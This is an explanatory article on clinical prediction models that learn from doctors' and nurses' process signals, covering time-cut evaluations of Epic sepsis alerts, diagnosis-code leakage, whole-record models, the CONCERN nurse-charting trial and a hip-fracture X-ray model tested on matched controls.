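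They also suggest a use for the baseline that doesn't depend on the bar. Suppose a patient has a CT scan of the lung arteries to look for a clot. A model of the doctors' behaviour puts the patient at low risk because the doctors did nothing further after the scan, but a model that reads the scan puts the patient at high risk. Someone should then look again, because either the image model is wrong or the doctors have missed something.

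### Heart attacks, and suspicions that go away

The researchers also trained models only on heart-attack patients from 2013 to 2017 and tested them on heart-attack patients from 2018. These models did better than the general models trained on all patients. The paper's explanation is that an order means different things in different patients, so orders are more useful to a model once a doctor has made the diagnosis. For example, a troponin test is routine after a heart attack but a bad sign after a hip operation.

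This is plausible, but the result is weak evidence for it. Test results also mean different things in different patients, so a model built on physiology might gain from the same specialised training. The researchers also identified the heart-attack patients by billing group, which a hospital assigns after the stay. The group is therefore not available on the first day, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the right group in advance is a key challenge.

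The charges model is an extreme case of the problem they describe with ruled-out conditions, where a model still predicts a high risk after a test has come back normal. The two troponin charges on the sample bill would look the same whether the results were abnormal or normal. In such a case, they write, the model is unlikely to be accurate until the clinician's next steps are in the record, and by then the clinician has already changed course.

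### Sepsis alerts before and after the first order

A sepsis alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor has thought of sepsis, because sepsis kills quickly and early antibiotics help. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals installed. The original version uses a weighted sum to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics. Yang and colleagues write that Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 and that an outside evaluation of 38,455 stays found an AUC of 0.63.

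*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the original model's accuracy came from predictions made before doctors acted. The study used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) met a computable definition of sepsis. The target is therefore a diagnosis, not an outcome such as death. The researchers took an order for a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), a lactate measurement, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as a sign that staff had begun to suspect sepsis. They scored the same model over three time windows.

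| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model is no better than guessing, since about 5% of the flagged stays had sepsis, the same share as among all stays. The usual practice of stopping when the patient meets the sepsis criteria doesn't prevent this, because in 85% of the sepsis cases staff had already placed at least one of the four orders.

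Kamran and colleagues also cut at each order separately. Cutting at the blood culture order lowered the AUC to 0.53, while cutting at the fluid order barely changed it (0.61). They suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model's information improves at that point. Fluid orders were less informative, and fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had one.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the differences in the table. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score the model produced within the window, since an alert fires the first time the score crosses the threshold. A longer window gives more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, which probably inflates the AUC of 0.87. In the last row, patients without sepsis tend to have the longer window. Half of the sepsis patients met the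 criteria within five hours, and most had an order before that, while a patient without sepsis who never had such an order had every score up to discharge counted. This may be why the AUC is below 0.5.

The early windows also contain less data. The median sepsis patient had 79 orders when the criteria were met and 22 at the first sign of suspicion. To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a second model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 at the same cutoff, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. So a good part of the decline would have occurred even in a model that didn't use doctors' orders. Kamran and colleagues attribute the decline to both causes. They conclude that Epic's model was more sensitive to the timing of treatment than the comparison model, a weaker claim than the drop to 0.47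 alone suggests.

### Choosing the cut and paying for it

This method, the *time-cut test*, works for any model that makes repeated predictions. The evaluator chooses an event that marks the start of clinical suspicion, discards all predictions made after it, and scores the rest against the same outcome. Unlike the process-only baseline, the test doesn't require access to the model's inputs, so it can be used on commercial products.

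Most of the difficulty is in choosing the event that marks when clinicians recognized the condition. Yang and colleagues compare four kinds. A note such as "suspected bile leak" is closest to the moment of recognition, but doctors write notes late and inconsistently. Test orders have clear times, though some come from a screening protocol and reflect no suspicion. Treatments are well defined but usually come too late, because the clinician has already made the decision. Diagnosis codes come later still, sometimes by days. Yang and colleagues advise evaluators to fix the event in advance and repeat the analysis with the alternatives.

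The time when a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis is a poor reference point for judging whether a model's prediction is early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that most researchers use. A model could therefore predict sepsis several hours before the patient meets that definition, but after clinicians would have started treatment.

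Counting only predictions made before the blood culture order removes the easiest cases along with any information the model gets from the order. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis. Sixty arrive visibly ill and staff order blood cultures at once, while the other forty look fairly well for a day. A model that uses only temperature and blood pressure ranks each visibly ill patient above 95% of the patients without sepsis, and each of the others above 60%. Its AUC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. Under this test, the sixty drop out because no predictions precede their orders, and the AUC falls to 0.60 even though the model never used the orders.

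For this reason, Yang and colleagues say the size of the drop can't measure how much a model relies on clinicians' judgement. The test does show how well the model performs at the stage where people intend to use it, which is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert. Even this result may overstate the model's performance, since a worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure more often long before anyone places an order.

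*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses a variant that selects patients rather than predictions. It measures the model's performance separately for sepsis patients whom staff had screened within 30 minutes of triage, with a blood culture or a nurse's sepsis order set, and for those they had not. This shows directly whether a model catches the cases that staff miss at triage. The unscreened patients were again harder for the model.

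Yang and colleagues propose a more demanding test of claims that a model recognised a change before the doctors did. Reviewers would read each record as it stood at a given hour, such as 6 am on the third day after pancreatic surgery, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient had departed from the expected recovery. The evaluator could then compare when the change became recognisable, when the model issued its alert and when the doctors placed their first order. An alert that came after the change was recognisable but before the first order would be evidence of early recognition. Because this would take a lot of reviewers' time, Yang and colleagues suggest limiting it to a sample.

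### The newer sepsis model

The Michigan result applies to the original Epic model, and later work on that version mostly agrees with it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and reports a median warning time of 0 minutes. In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from decision trees that each hospital system can retrain on its own patients. By August 2025, according to the company, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

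*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The updated model had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the cases it caught, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. The old version scored lower at every site.

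That looks like a clear pass, with some reservations. The evaluation left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were also live, so they could prompt the orders that the Sepsis-3 label requires. At a threshold that caught 60% of the cases, 74% to 87% of flagged visits were false alarms.

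Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of live alerts by running the new version without showing its scores to staff. They collected scores for 198,494 visits in the hospital group that includes the two Boston hospitals from the blood-test study, then repeated Kamran's test. With the Sepsis-3 label, counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUC of 0.89. They conclude that the new model performs no worse when limited to predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis.

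Much of this follows from the study's design. The clock for a Sepsis-3 case stops at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already dropped nearly everything that the extra cut would remove. Under a different definition, based on vital signs and organ function, the same cut lowered the AUC slightly. Cutting the data at the first lactate order could still make a difference under Sepsis-3, and it lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

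Even the 0.75 is hard to interpret. A second measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut. That measure tends to rise when a larger share of the test patients have the condition, so the lactate cut probably changed which patients were in the test as well as what information the model had. The new model seems to depend much less on doctors' orders than the old one, but these two studies don't establish that it is independent of them.

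The choice of scoring rule matters as much as the choice of cut. Lichtner (2026) distinguishes a single prediction at a fixed time before onset, the peak score over the stay, and continuous evaluation, which uses every prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied two such rules to the new Epic model in 31,951 stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before onset and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The second rule is closer to the situation of a doctor who looks at one score at one moment.

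Restricting the data cannot fix the label, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a model flags a patient whose infection everyone missed, the alert counts as a false alarm. The model can also score well by predicting which patients doctors will treat.

### Codes from after the event

The models in the sepsis studies relied on doctors' judgement, but the orders reflecting that judgement were already in the record when the models made their predictions. *Leakage* is a cruder fault, in which a model receives information that did not yet exist at the time of prediction. Diagnosis codes are a common source of leakage. According to *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, professional coders usually enter them after discharge for billing, without a time stamp, and sometimes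 code a condition that doctors had only considered.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, including Beaulieu-Jones, 2025) measured how much such codes can inflate a score. The team used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and predicted death in hospital for 422,534 admissions using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Three standard methods reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than published models that also used the rest of the record, and higher than the 0.95 Rajkomar reached with full records on different patients.

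The leaked codes include cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care", none of which would help a doctor on the day of admission. One of the more useful codes in the decision-tree model was a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that coders record such a minor problem only when a patient has nothing worse, which would make the code a sign of good health. If so, the leaked information also includes a process signal.

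A review of 100 often-cited prediction studies based on MIMIC data found that 92 predicted something within the same admission. Of these, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although MIMIC's documentation warns against it. The 37 results are not necessarily all badly inflated, because the review counted the use of codes without re-running the models. A study that used only codes for lifelong conditions such as diabetes would have leaked little information about the outcome.

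The "present on admission" flag that American hospitals attach to diagnoses doesn't solve the problem, because coders add it after they have assigned the code, so it also relies on hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the record system had stored by the time of prediction, and taking diagnoses from earlier admissions or from a dated problem list.

Leakage can also occur when the time stamps are correct. The data-extraction guide gives the example of predicting death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment. By then, staff and family already know the patient will die. The guide suggests using the first contact with palliative care as the outcome instead, so that the model predicts while the patient's survival is still uncertain.

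Doctors' notes have the same weakness. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) describes how notes can reveal plans and expected discharge dates to a model that is supposed to predict the discharge. According to *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), the usual filters, which drop late notes and delete explicit discharge terms, don't reliably catch indirect cues. The first paper treats structured data such as diagnoses and laboratory values as relatively safe, but the MIMIC results suggest otherwise for diagnosis codes.

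When the target is a disease, the leak often comes from the investigation that led to the diagnosis. Researchers have tried two remedies. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) removed four suspicious codes, including those for a lump and for difficulty swallowing. The best model's C-index, a version of the AUC for the time until an event, fell from 0.916 to 0.882. The drop is modest, but the check is weak because other codes from the same appointments stayed in. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* (2026), a Brazilian study, instead discarded everything from the 12 months before the first heart-failure code. This is safer because it doesn't require guessing which codes are suspicious, but it also removes any true early symptoms from that year.

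### Models pre-trained on whole records

Many newer models start from general training on entire health records, much as language models start from general text. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* warned in 2021 against models that learn a clinician's most likely next step, which is a large part of the training task for some of these newer models. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) introduces Comet, a family of models trained on 115 billion medical events from a database run by Epic. The models generate a patient's next event, which may be a diagnosis, a drug order, a test result or the passage of time, and make predictions about the patient by generating possible futures. Because they also learn to generate results, they do more than imitate doctors. But a model that has learned when doctors order lactate will forecast outcomes well for the same reason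 as the charges model.

A model can also score well by repeating what is already in the record, because a chronic diagnosis such as dementia reappears at visit after visit. In *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the records of 1.29 million patients of a New York hospital system to predict the contents of each patient's next visit. They measured an "on-time rate", the share of correctly flagged patients whom the model had flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis. When they changed the training to give less weight to repeated entries, the on-time rate rose but the ordinary accuracy measures fell, so a developer who used only the ordinary measures would have picked the model that was worse at early warning.

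For the main test, the researchers excluded patients who already had a dementia diagnosis or received one within a year of the prediction. On this test, the model reached an AUC of 0.814 for a first dementia diagnosis within two years, against 0.731 for a comparison model trained specifically for the task. The comparison model did slightly better on precision, which matters more for a rare condition. The general training still contained one process signal, because the model receives the date of the next visit before it predicts what the visit will contain. In Boston, the time between two tests was often the best single predictor of survival.

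Pre-training has brought only modest gains on the outcomes from the charges study. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.844 for long stays, against 0.814 for its best baseline and 0.82 for the model based on hospital charges. For readmission, it reached about 0.81, no better than its baseline but well above the charges model's 0.71. The two studies used different datasets, so their results are not directly comparable. The readmission gap may arise because Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did not link each stay to the patient's other stays, so their model had no count of recent visits. A whole-record model can work out such counts, which were the strongest predictors of readmission at the hospital Caruana studied.

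Predictions made long before doctors had reason to investigate are evidence that these models can do more than follow a doctor's decisions. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) compares two pre-trained models with simpler ones at predicting diagnoses of 26 types of cancer. The pre-trained models predicted better three years before diagnosis than a standard model did one year before. Few patients are under investigation for a cancer three years ahead, so test orders for that cancer are unlikely to explain the result. Some process signals remain even then, because frequent visits to doctors give people fuller records and more chances of a diagnosis.

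## Nurses' charting: a randomised trial of an alarm built on process signals

A model that learns from doctors' orders gives those doctors little new information, but this is less of a problem when a model learns from one group of staff and reports to another. Nurses see a ward patient many times a day and chart what they notice, while doctors divide their time between wards and seldom read most of those entries. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is an early warning system that estimates from the nurses' charting how worried they are about each patient, and shows the estimate to the whole team. Researchers led by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and Kenrick Cato of the University of Pennsylvania built the system and have tested it in a randomised trial. It is close to a process-only baseline in everyday use.

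### What a worried nurse writes down

Hospital policy sets how often nurses must measure vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient often does more than the policy requires. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who measures every two hours on a ward that requires it every six. Another nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 instead of the usual 90. A heart rate of 60 is normal for most people, so the number alone would not worry a doctor glancing at the chart.

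Oxygen is a clearer example, because a patient's blood oxygen reading can stay normal while the patient gets worse and needs more and more supplemental oxygen to maintain it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) reports that nurses told the developers they type comments beside the reading to point this out to doctors. These comments were a consistently strong signal, and so were extra entries for breathing rate. Breathing rate is the only vital sign that hospital staff still measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so each extra entry means that a nurse chose to count the patient's breaths.

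### From the chart to a coloured icon

The 2021 version of the model has 15 inputs for nurses' actions, including measuring each vital sign, commenting on it, giving an as-needed drug, withholding a scheduled one and writing a note. The developers split each of these inputs in two, according to whether the nurse acted at a common or an uncommon hour. Another 21 inputs record topics in the nurses' notes, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or "general concern", and four record the time. For vital signs, the model uses the number and timing of the entries, not their values.

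The developers trained the trial's model on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. It predicts whether a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, develop sepsis, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team (emergency staff who come to the bedside) in the next 24 hours. Every hour, the system recalculates each patient's risk and puts a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the list that staff see when they log in. No alarm sounds. Staff can double-click the icon to see which factors produced the score.

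The inputs mix process signals with information about the patient's body, such as a note about chest pain. The prediction target also depends partly on staff decisions, such as calling the rapid response team, and a nurse's concern is a frequent reason for that call. The model's average AUC of about 0.95 in development therefore partly reflects its ability to predict what a worried nurse will do next.

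The usual early warning scores are based on the values of vital signs. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), for example, gives points for seven measurements, and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is similar. A patient with normal readings scores low on both, however often the nurse takes them. In CONCERN, a run of normal readings taken at odd hours can raise the patient's estimated risk.

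The developers' best-known claim is that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than these scores. It rests on a likelihood ratio:

L(x, h) = P(score x | event h hours later) / P(score x | no event h hours later)

A red CONCERN icon 48 hours before an event had about the same ratio as a high MEWS or NEWS score 6 hours before one, which is a difference of 42 hours. This figure compares the average strength of two warnings. It doesn't mean that the icon turned red 42 hours before the other scores rose in the same patient. It also depends on the cutoffs, since a red icon reserved for very few patients will tend to have a higher ratio than a warning that covers many. *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) attributes the 42-hour figure to the randomised trial, but the trial did not compare CONCERN with another score.

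### The trial

*Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), gives the same main results. The researchers randomised 74 units in four hospitals from two health systems in the northeastern United States. Staff saw the icon for patients on 37 units and worked as usual on the other 37. The trial ran for a year in each system, starting in October 2020 in one and October 2021 in the other.

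The analysis covers 60,893 stays by adults who spent more than 24 hours in hospital and at least 12 on a study unit. It excludes patients in palliative care and those with a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's events.

| | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Unadjusted ratio | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
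| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.82 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.16 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.80 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

The ratios are hazard ratios, except for length of stay, where the ratio compares averages. The reported 35.6% reduction in the risk of death comes from the adjusted hazard ratio of 0.644. The absolute difference in mortality is 0.4 percentage points, which NEJM Journal Watch converts to one death avoided for every 250 patients. Readmissions within 30 days did not differ between the groups.

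Two of the reported figures don't match the trial's results. The preprint reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 is an 8.6% reduction, as is the difference between the average stays of 157.9 hours with the icon and 172.7 without it. David Albers, one of the developers, told Casey that 12% more people left the hospital alive. This figure seems to come from the unadjusted hazard ratio of 1.116 for discharge, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups went home. The share who went home alive without any of the events in the table was 93.1% with the icon and 91.6% without it.

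### Which deaths the trial counted

With the icon, 181 deaths, 123 arrests, 1,461 cases of sepsis, 505 transfers and 30,754 uneventful discharges add up to 33,024, the whole group. The usual-care column also adds up to its group's total, so each stay appears once, under whichever event came first. A patient in the icon group who developed sepsis on Tuesday and died on Friday is counted under sepsis, not among the 181 deaths.

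The rates of 0.55% and 0.95% count only deaths with no earlier sepsis, arrest or unplanned transfer on record. About 2,090 patients in each group had one of those events first. If one in ten of them later died, the rates leave out more than 200 deaths in each group.

The icon increased transfers to intensive care, and the table's row for deaths leaves out patients who died after a transfer. This could explain only part of the fall in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. It had 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths, so even if every extra transfer had ended in death, more than half of the reduction would remain. The icon group also had fewer cases of sepsis, so the fall in deaths did not come from counting them as sepsis instead. The benefit is probably not just a result of how deaths were counted, but a count of all deaths in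 hospital would be much better evidence.

Excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders could have a similar effect. If a red icon led doctors to discuss resuscitation with families sooner, more dying patients on those units would have had such an order before any event, and so would have been excluded from the analysis.

### How alike the two sets of units were

The researchers randomised units, and the hospitals decided which unit each patient went to. Randomising 74 units leaves more room for chance imbalance than randomising 60,893 patients individually, and the two groups did differ. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the icon group had 9. Usual-care patients were about a year older and had a higher average score on the Charlson index, which counts chronic illnesses (3.51 against 3.11). Rossetti and colleagues treat these differences as negligible because the standardised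 differences were all below 0.2, a fairly lenient cutoff.

Adjustment shrank the reduction in sepsis from 18% to 7.5%, so more than half of it reflected differences between the patients. The result for death hardly moved, which is reassuring. But the adjustment covered chronic illness, age, sex, race, ethnicity, site and time in intensive care, and not how acutely ill patients were when they arrived. The analysis of length of stay did not adjust for intensive care. Patients there tend to stay longer, so the three extra intensive care units may explain part of the shorter stays.

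The researchers planned to collect six months of data from before the trial. According to the supplement, they dropped the plan because so many patients moved between units that a unit-by-unit analysis wasn't possible, and they considered the earlier data unnecessary for an analysis by patient. The data would still have been useful for checking whether the two sets of units already had different death rates.

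Published commentary has not discussed any of this. In a short, enthusiastic review, Liu's only reservation was that hospitals would be prudent to expand their intensive care capacity first.

### Passing on a suspicion

In their 2021 design paper, Rossetti and colleagues write that "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk", so the icon is there to alert the rest of the team. If no nurse is worried about a patient, the icon will usually stay green, even if the patient is deteriorating. A nurse with too many patients may also chart less, which would make a dangerous shift look calm. In the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues acknowledge that staff might overlook patients with a green icon, and the training told staff not to treat the score as definitive.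 However, the model combines entries from several nurses over a day, so it may add up small worries that nobody had put together.

If the score mostly relays someone's suspicion, its value should depend on who receives it. An older trial, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), is consistent with this. Its automated alert identified high-risk patients well: 10.4% of flagged patients died, compared with 1.2% of the others. Yet sending the alert to a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. If the nurse already suspected trouble, the alert would have added little, but the trial did not test that explanation.

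The CONCERN trial is evidence that patients benefit when the team can see and act on the score. It doesn't show that charting patterns predict better than vital signs, because the trial compared the score with usual care, not with a vital-sign score on the same icon. Vital-sign systems have a mixed record. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* reports no significant effect on deaths (hazard ratio 0.96, interval 0.68 to 1.36).

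A score that includes measured values can still do well when its alerts reach people who will act. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, sends alerts from Epic's deterioration index straight to rapid response teams. The index uses vital signs, test results and nurses' assessments. After the group introduced the system, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and team call-outs rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays. This comparison over time was not randomised, so other changes in care may have contributed.

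The trial also did not compare CONCERN with systems that have nurses record their worry directly, such as the Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score. CONCERN's developers object that such systems add to the paperwork, whereas CONCERN requires no new entries. That is a practical advantage, but the trial leaves open whether recording worry directly would have saved as many lives. If so, the machine learning is a convenience.

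### When the charting changes

A score built on charting depends on charting habits staying roughly as they were in the training data. Suppose a ward requires vital signs every six hours. Over 12 hours, a patient the nurse isn't worried about has two sets of readings, and a patient whose worried nurse checks every two hours has six. If the hospital then requires two-hourly readings for everyone, every patient has six, the count that used to indicate a worried nurse. CONCERN compares the volume of incoming data with past volumes and emails the team when they differ, which should catch a sudden change like this one, though a slow drift would be harder to notice.

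Hospitals' usual charting habits also differ. The two health systems that supplied the development data used different record software, and one held about 5,600 data points per patient while the other held about 1,000. The hour of a blood test presents the same difficulty, because it depends on when a hospital does its rounds.

New equipment changes charting too. *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* reports that nurses recorded more extra sets of vital signs after their wards introduced continuous monitoring, although patients were no less ill when they reached intensive care. Some hospitals use charts that score vital signs and specify a response. *When Nurses Worry* describes one on which a score of three may prompt the nurse to measure again within the hour. On such a ward, some of the extra charting would come from the patient's readings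 and a rule rather than the nurse's intuition.

The developers expect automatic streaming of vital signs to reduce manual entries and nurses to add more comments instead. They say they will adapt the model as this happens. Note-writing may also change. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) discusses ambient documentation, in which software drafts the record from what people say at the bedside. If software writes the note, less can be inferred about the nurse from the fact that a note exists.

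The score can also change the charting it depends on. A yellow icon may lead staff to check the patient more often, and the extra checks help keep the icon yellow. A green icon may have the opposite effect. Nurses who learn which entries raise the score could use them to get a doctor's attention, which might be good for the patient but would change what the entries mean. Groenwold expected habits to shift most where clinicians can see what a model uses, as they can with CONCERN.

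The researchers' protocol allowed for a new version of the model every three months in case nurses changed how they charted in response to the alarm. After an interim analysis at the first site, they decided that no update was needed and used one version throughout. The trial's results include the effects of any such changes during that year, because the randomised comparison covers the model and the staff together, but they can't show what would happen after five years. Comparing how often nurses charted on the two sets of units would show whether the icon changed their habits, but the preprint does not report this comparison.

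If a red icon summons a doctor who saves the patient, the record will show intense charting by a worried nurse followed by a good outcome. A model retrained on such records would learn that intense charting signals less danger than it does, just as the Pittsburgh models learned that asthma protects against death from pneumonia.

### Since the trial

Most of the follow-up comes from the same team. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page reports that, among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer to intensive care, patients from units with the icon died less often and went home sooner. This may be because staff transferred them in time, or because the icon prompted transfers of less sick patients who would have survived anyway. In a second analysis, patients who later developed sepsis were more likely to survive if staff transferred them soon after the score rose, but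 it covers only 54 patients.

The modelling approach has worked outside the original hospitals. A 2025 study applied it to records from 208 American hospitals and again predicted deterioration from charting patterns. Columbia describes this validation as independent, although Rossetti and Cato are among the authors. Another paper, in press in 2026, finds that combining charting patterns with clinical values may be useful. In a rural hospital, the score agreed with expert chart reviewers for 97% of 265 patients, but the reviewers worked from the patients' records, so this is little evidence of how the score performs for patients whose nurses had missed something.

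Casey reported in June 2025 that some adult hospitals in the United States were using CONCERN. An observational study across five health systems is due to run until January 2027. The loss of a federal grant set back the team's plans for a children's version, though the American Nurses Foundation has since funded work in children's settings with fewer resources. Columbia's list of publications does not include a second randomised trial.

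## Hip X-rays: a fracture model tested on matched patients

In the studies so far, most process signals had their own entries in the record, such as an order time, a charge or a nurse's comment. Agniel and colleagues could put the hour of a blood test in one model and the result in another. An X-ray can't be split this way, because the same pixels show the bone, the make of the scanner and how the technician positioned the patient. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues changed which patients were in the test set rather than altering the images.

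The model was built to detect a diagnosis, hip fracture, rather than predict a later outcome such as death. The researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays from about 9,000 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. A language-processing program labeled each X-ray from the radiologist's report, counting it as negative if the report mentioned no fracture. The labels therefore reflect the radiologists' readings plus any errors the program made. Only 779 X-rays (3%) were labeled as fractures.

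### What the pixels give away

The researchers used Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They shrank each hip film to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through the network and kept the 2,048 numbers that describe the image just before the final layer. They then compressed these into ten principal components, which capture the main ways the films differ. A logistic regression, the only part of the model trained to predict fracture, made its predictions from these ten numbers.

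The fracture model was trained on 17,587 films and had an AUC of 0.78 on 5,970 films from other patients. The researchers then used the same image features to predict 19 other variables. Five described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, and whether the request for the film mentioned pain or a recent fall) and 14 described the care process, such as the department, the technician and the waiting time. All 19 were predictable to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

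The 1.00 for identifying the scanner is a little less impressive than it looks. For variables with many categories, the researchers generally kept only the two most common, so the model had to tell two scanners apart, not eleven. The 0.79 for predicting priority is more surprising, since a doctor sets the priority before the X-ray is taken. Perhaps urgent patients go to particular scanners or lie differently on the table, and these differences are visible in the image.

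The researchers also predicted fracture from the recorded variables, using only those that staff knew when they took the film:

| Inputs | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.78 |
| Patient variables only | 0.79 |
| Process variables only | 0.89 |
| Patient and process variables | 0.87 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 |
| Image, patient and process variables | 0.91 |

The process-only baseline did much better than the image model, and adding the image to the process variables did not improve the results. But the process variables alone also did slightly better than process and patient variables together. The model with both sets of variables wasn't using all its information well, so gaps of 0.02 in this table mean little.

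### Building the matched test set

The table shows that process variables predict fracture and can be detected from the image, but not that the image model used them. To find out whether it did, the researchers tested the same model on a *matched test set*, in which patients with and without a fracture have similar process and background variables. If both groups have the same mix of scanners, priorities and ages, detecting these variables doesn't help a model predict fracture.

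They built the set as follows:

1. Keep all 207 fracture films in the test data.
2. Choose the variables to match on.
3. Compare each fracture film with each of the 5,763 films without a fracture, using Gower's distance. Each variable contributes 0 if the two patients are the same and 1 if they are as different as possible, with numbers such as age falling in between, and the distance is the average.
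4. Take the closest film without a fracture as the "control" for that fracture film, remove it from the pool and go on to the next fracture.

The researchers did this for three lists of variables, and also drew controls at random, to check that a smaller test set didn't change the AUC by itself. The preprint of the paper, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), gives the number of films the model flagged in each set:

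| Controls chosen | AUC | Fracture films flagged | Control films flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 (75%) | 49 of 209 (23%) |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 (78%) | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Similar on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 (75%) | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Similar on patient and process variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 (74%) | 128 of 204 (63%) |

The controls differ from row to row, but the 207 fracture films stay the same, so the share of them that the model flags hardly changes. The more closely the controls' records resembled those of the fracture patients, the more often the model raised a false alarm. With full matching, the AUC was 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing.

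Matching on age and sex made almost no difference to the model's performance, so a team that matched only on demographics would have cleared it. According to Badgeley and colleagues, most developers who balanced their test sets at the time picked the normal films at random, and the rest matched on demographics.

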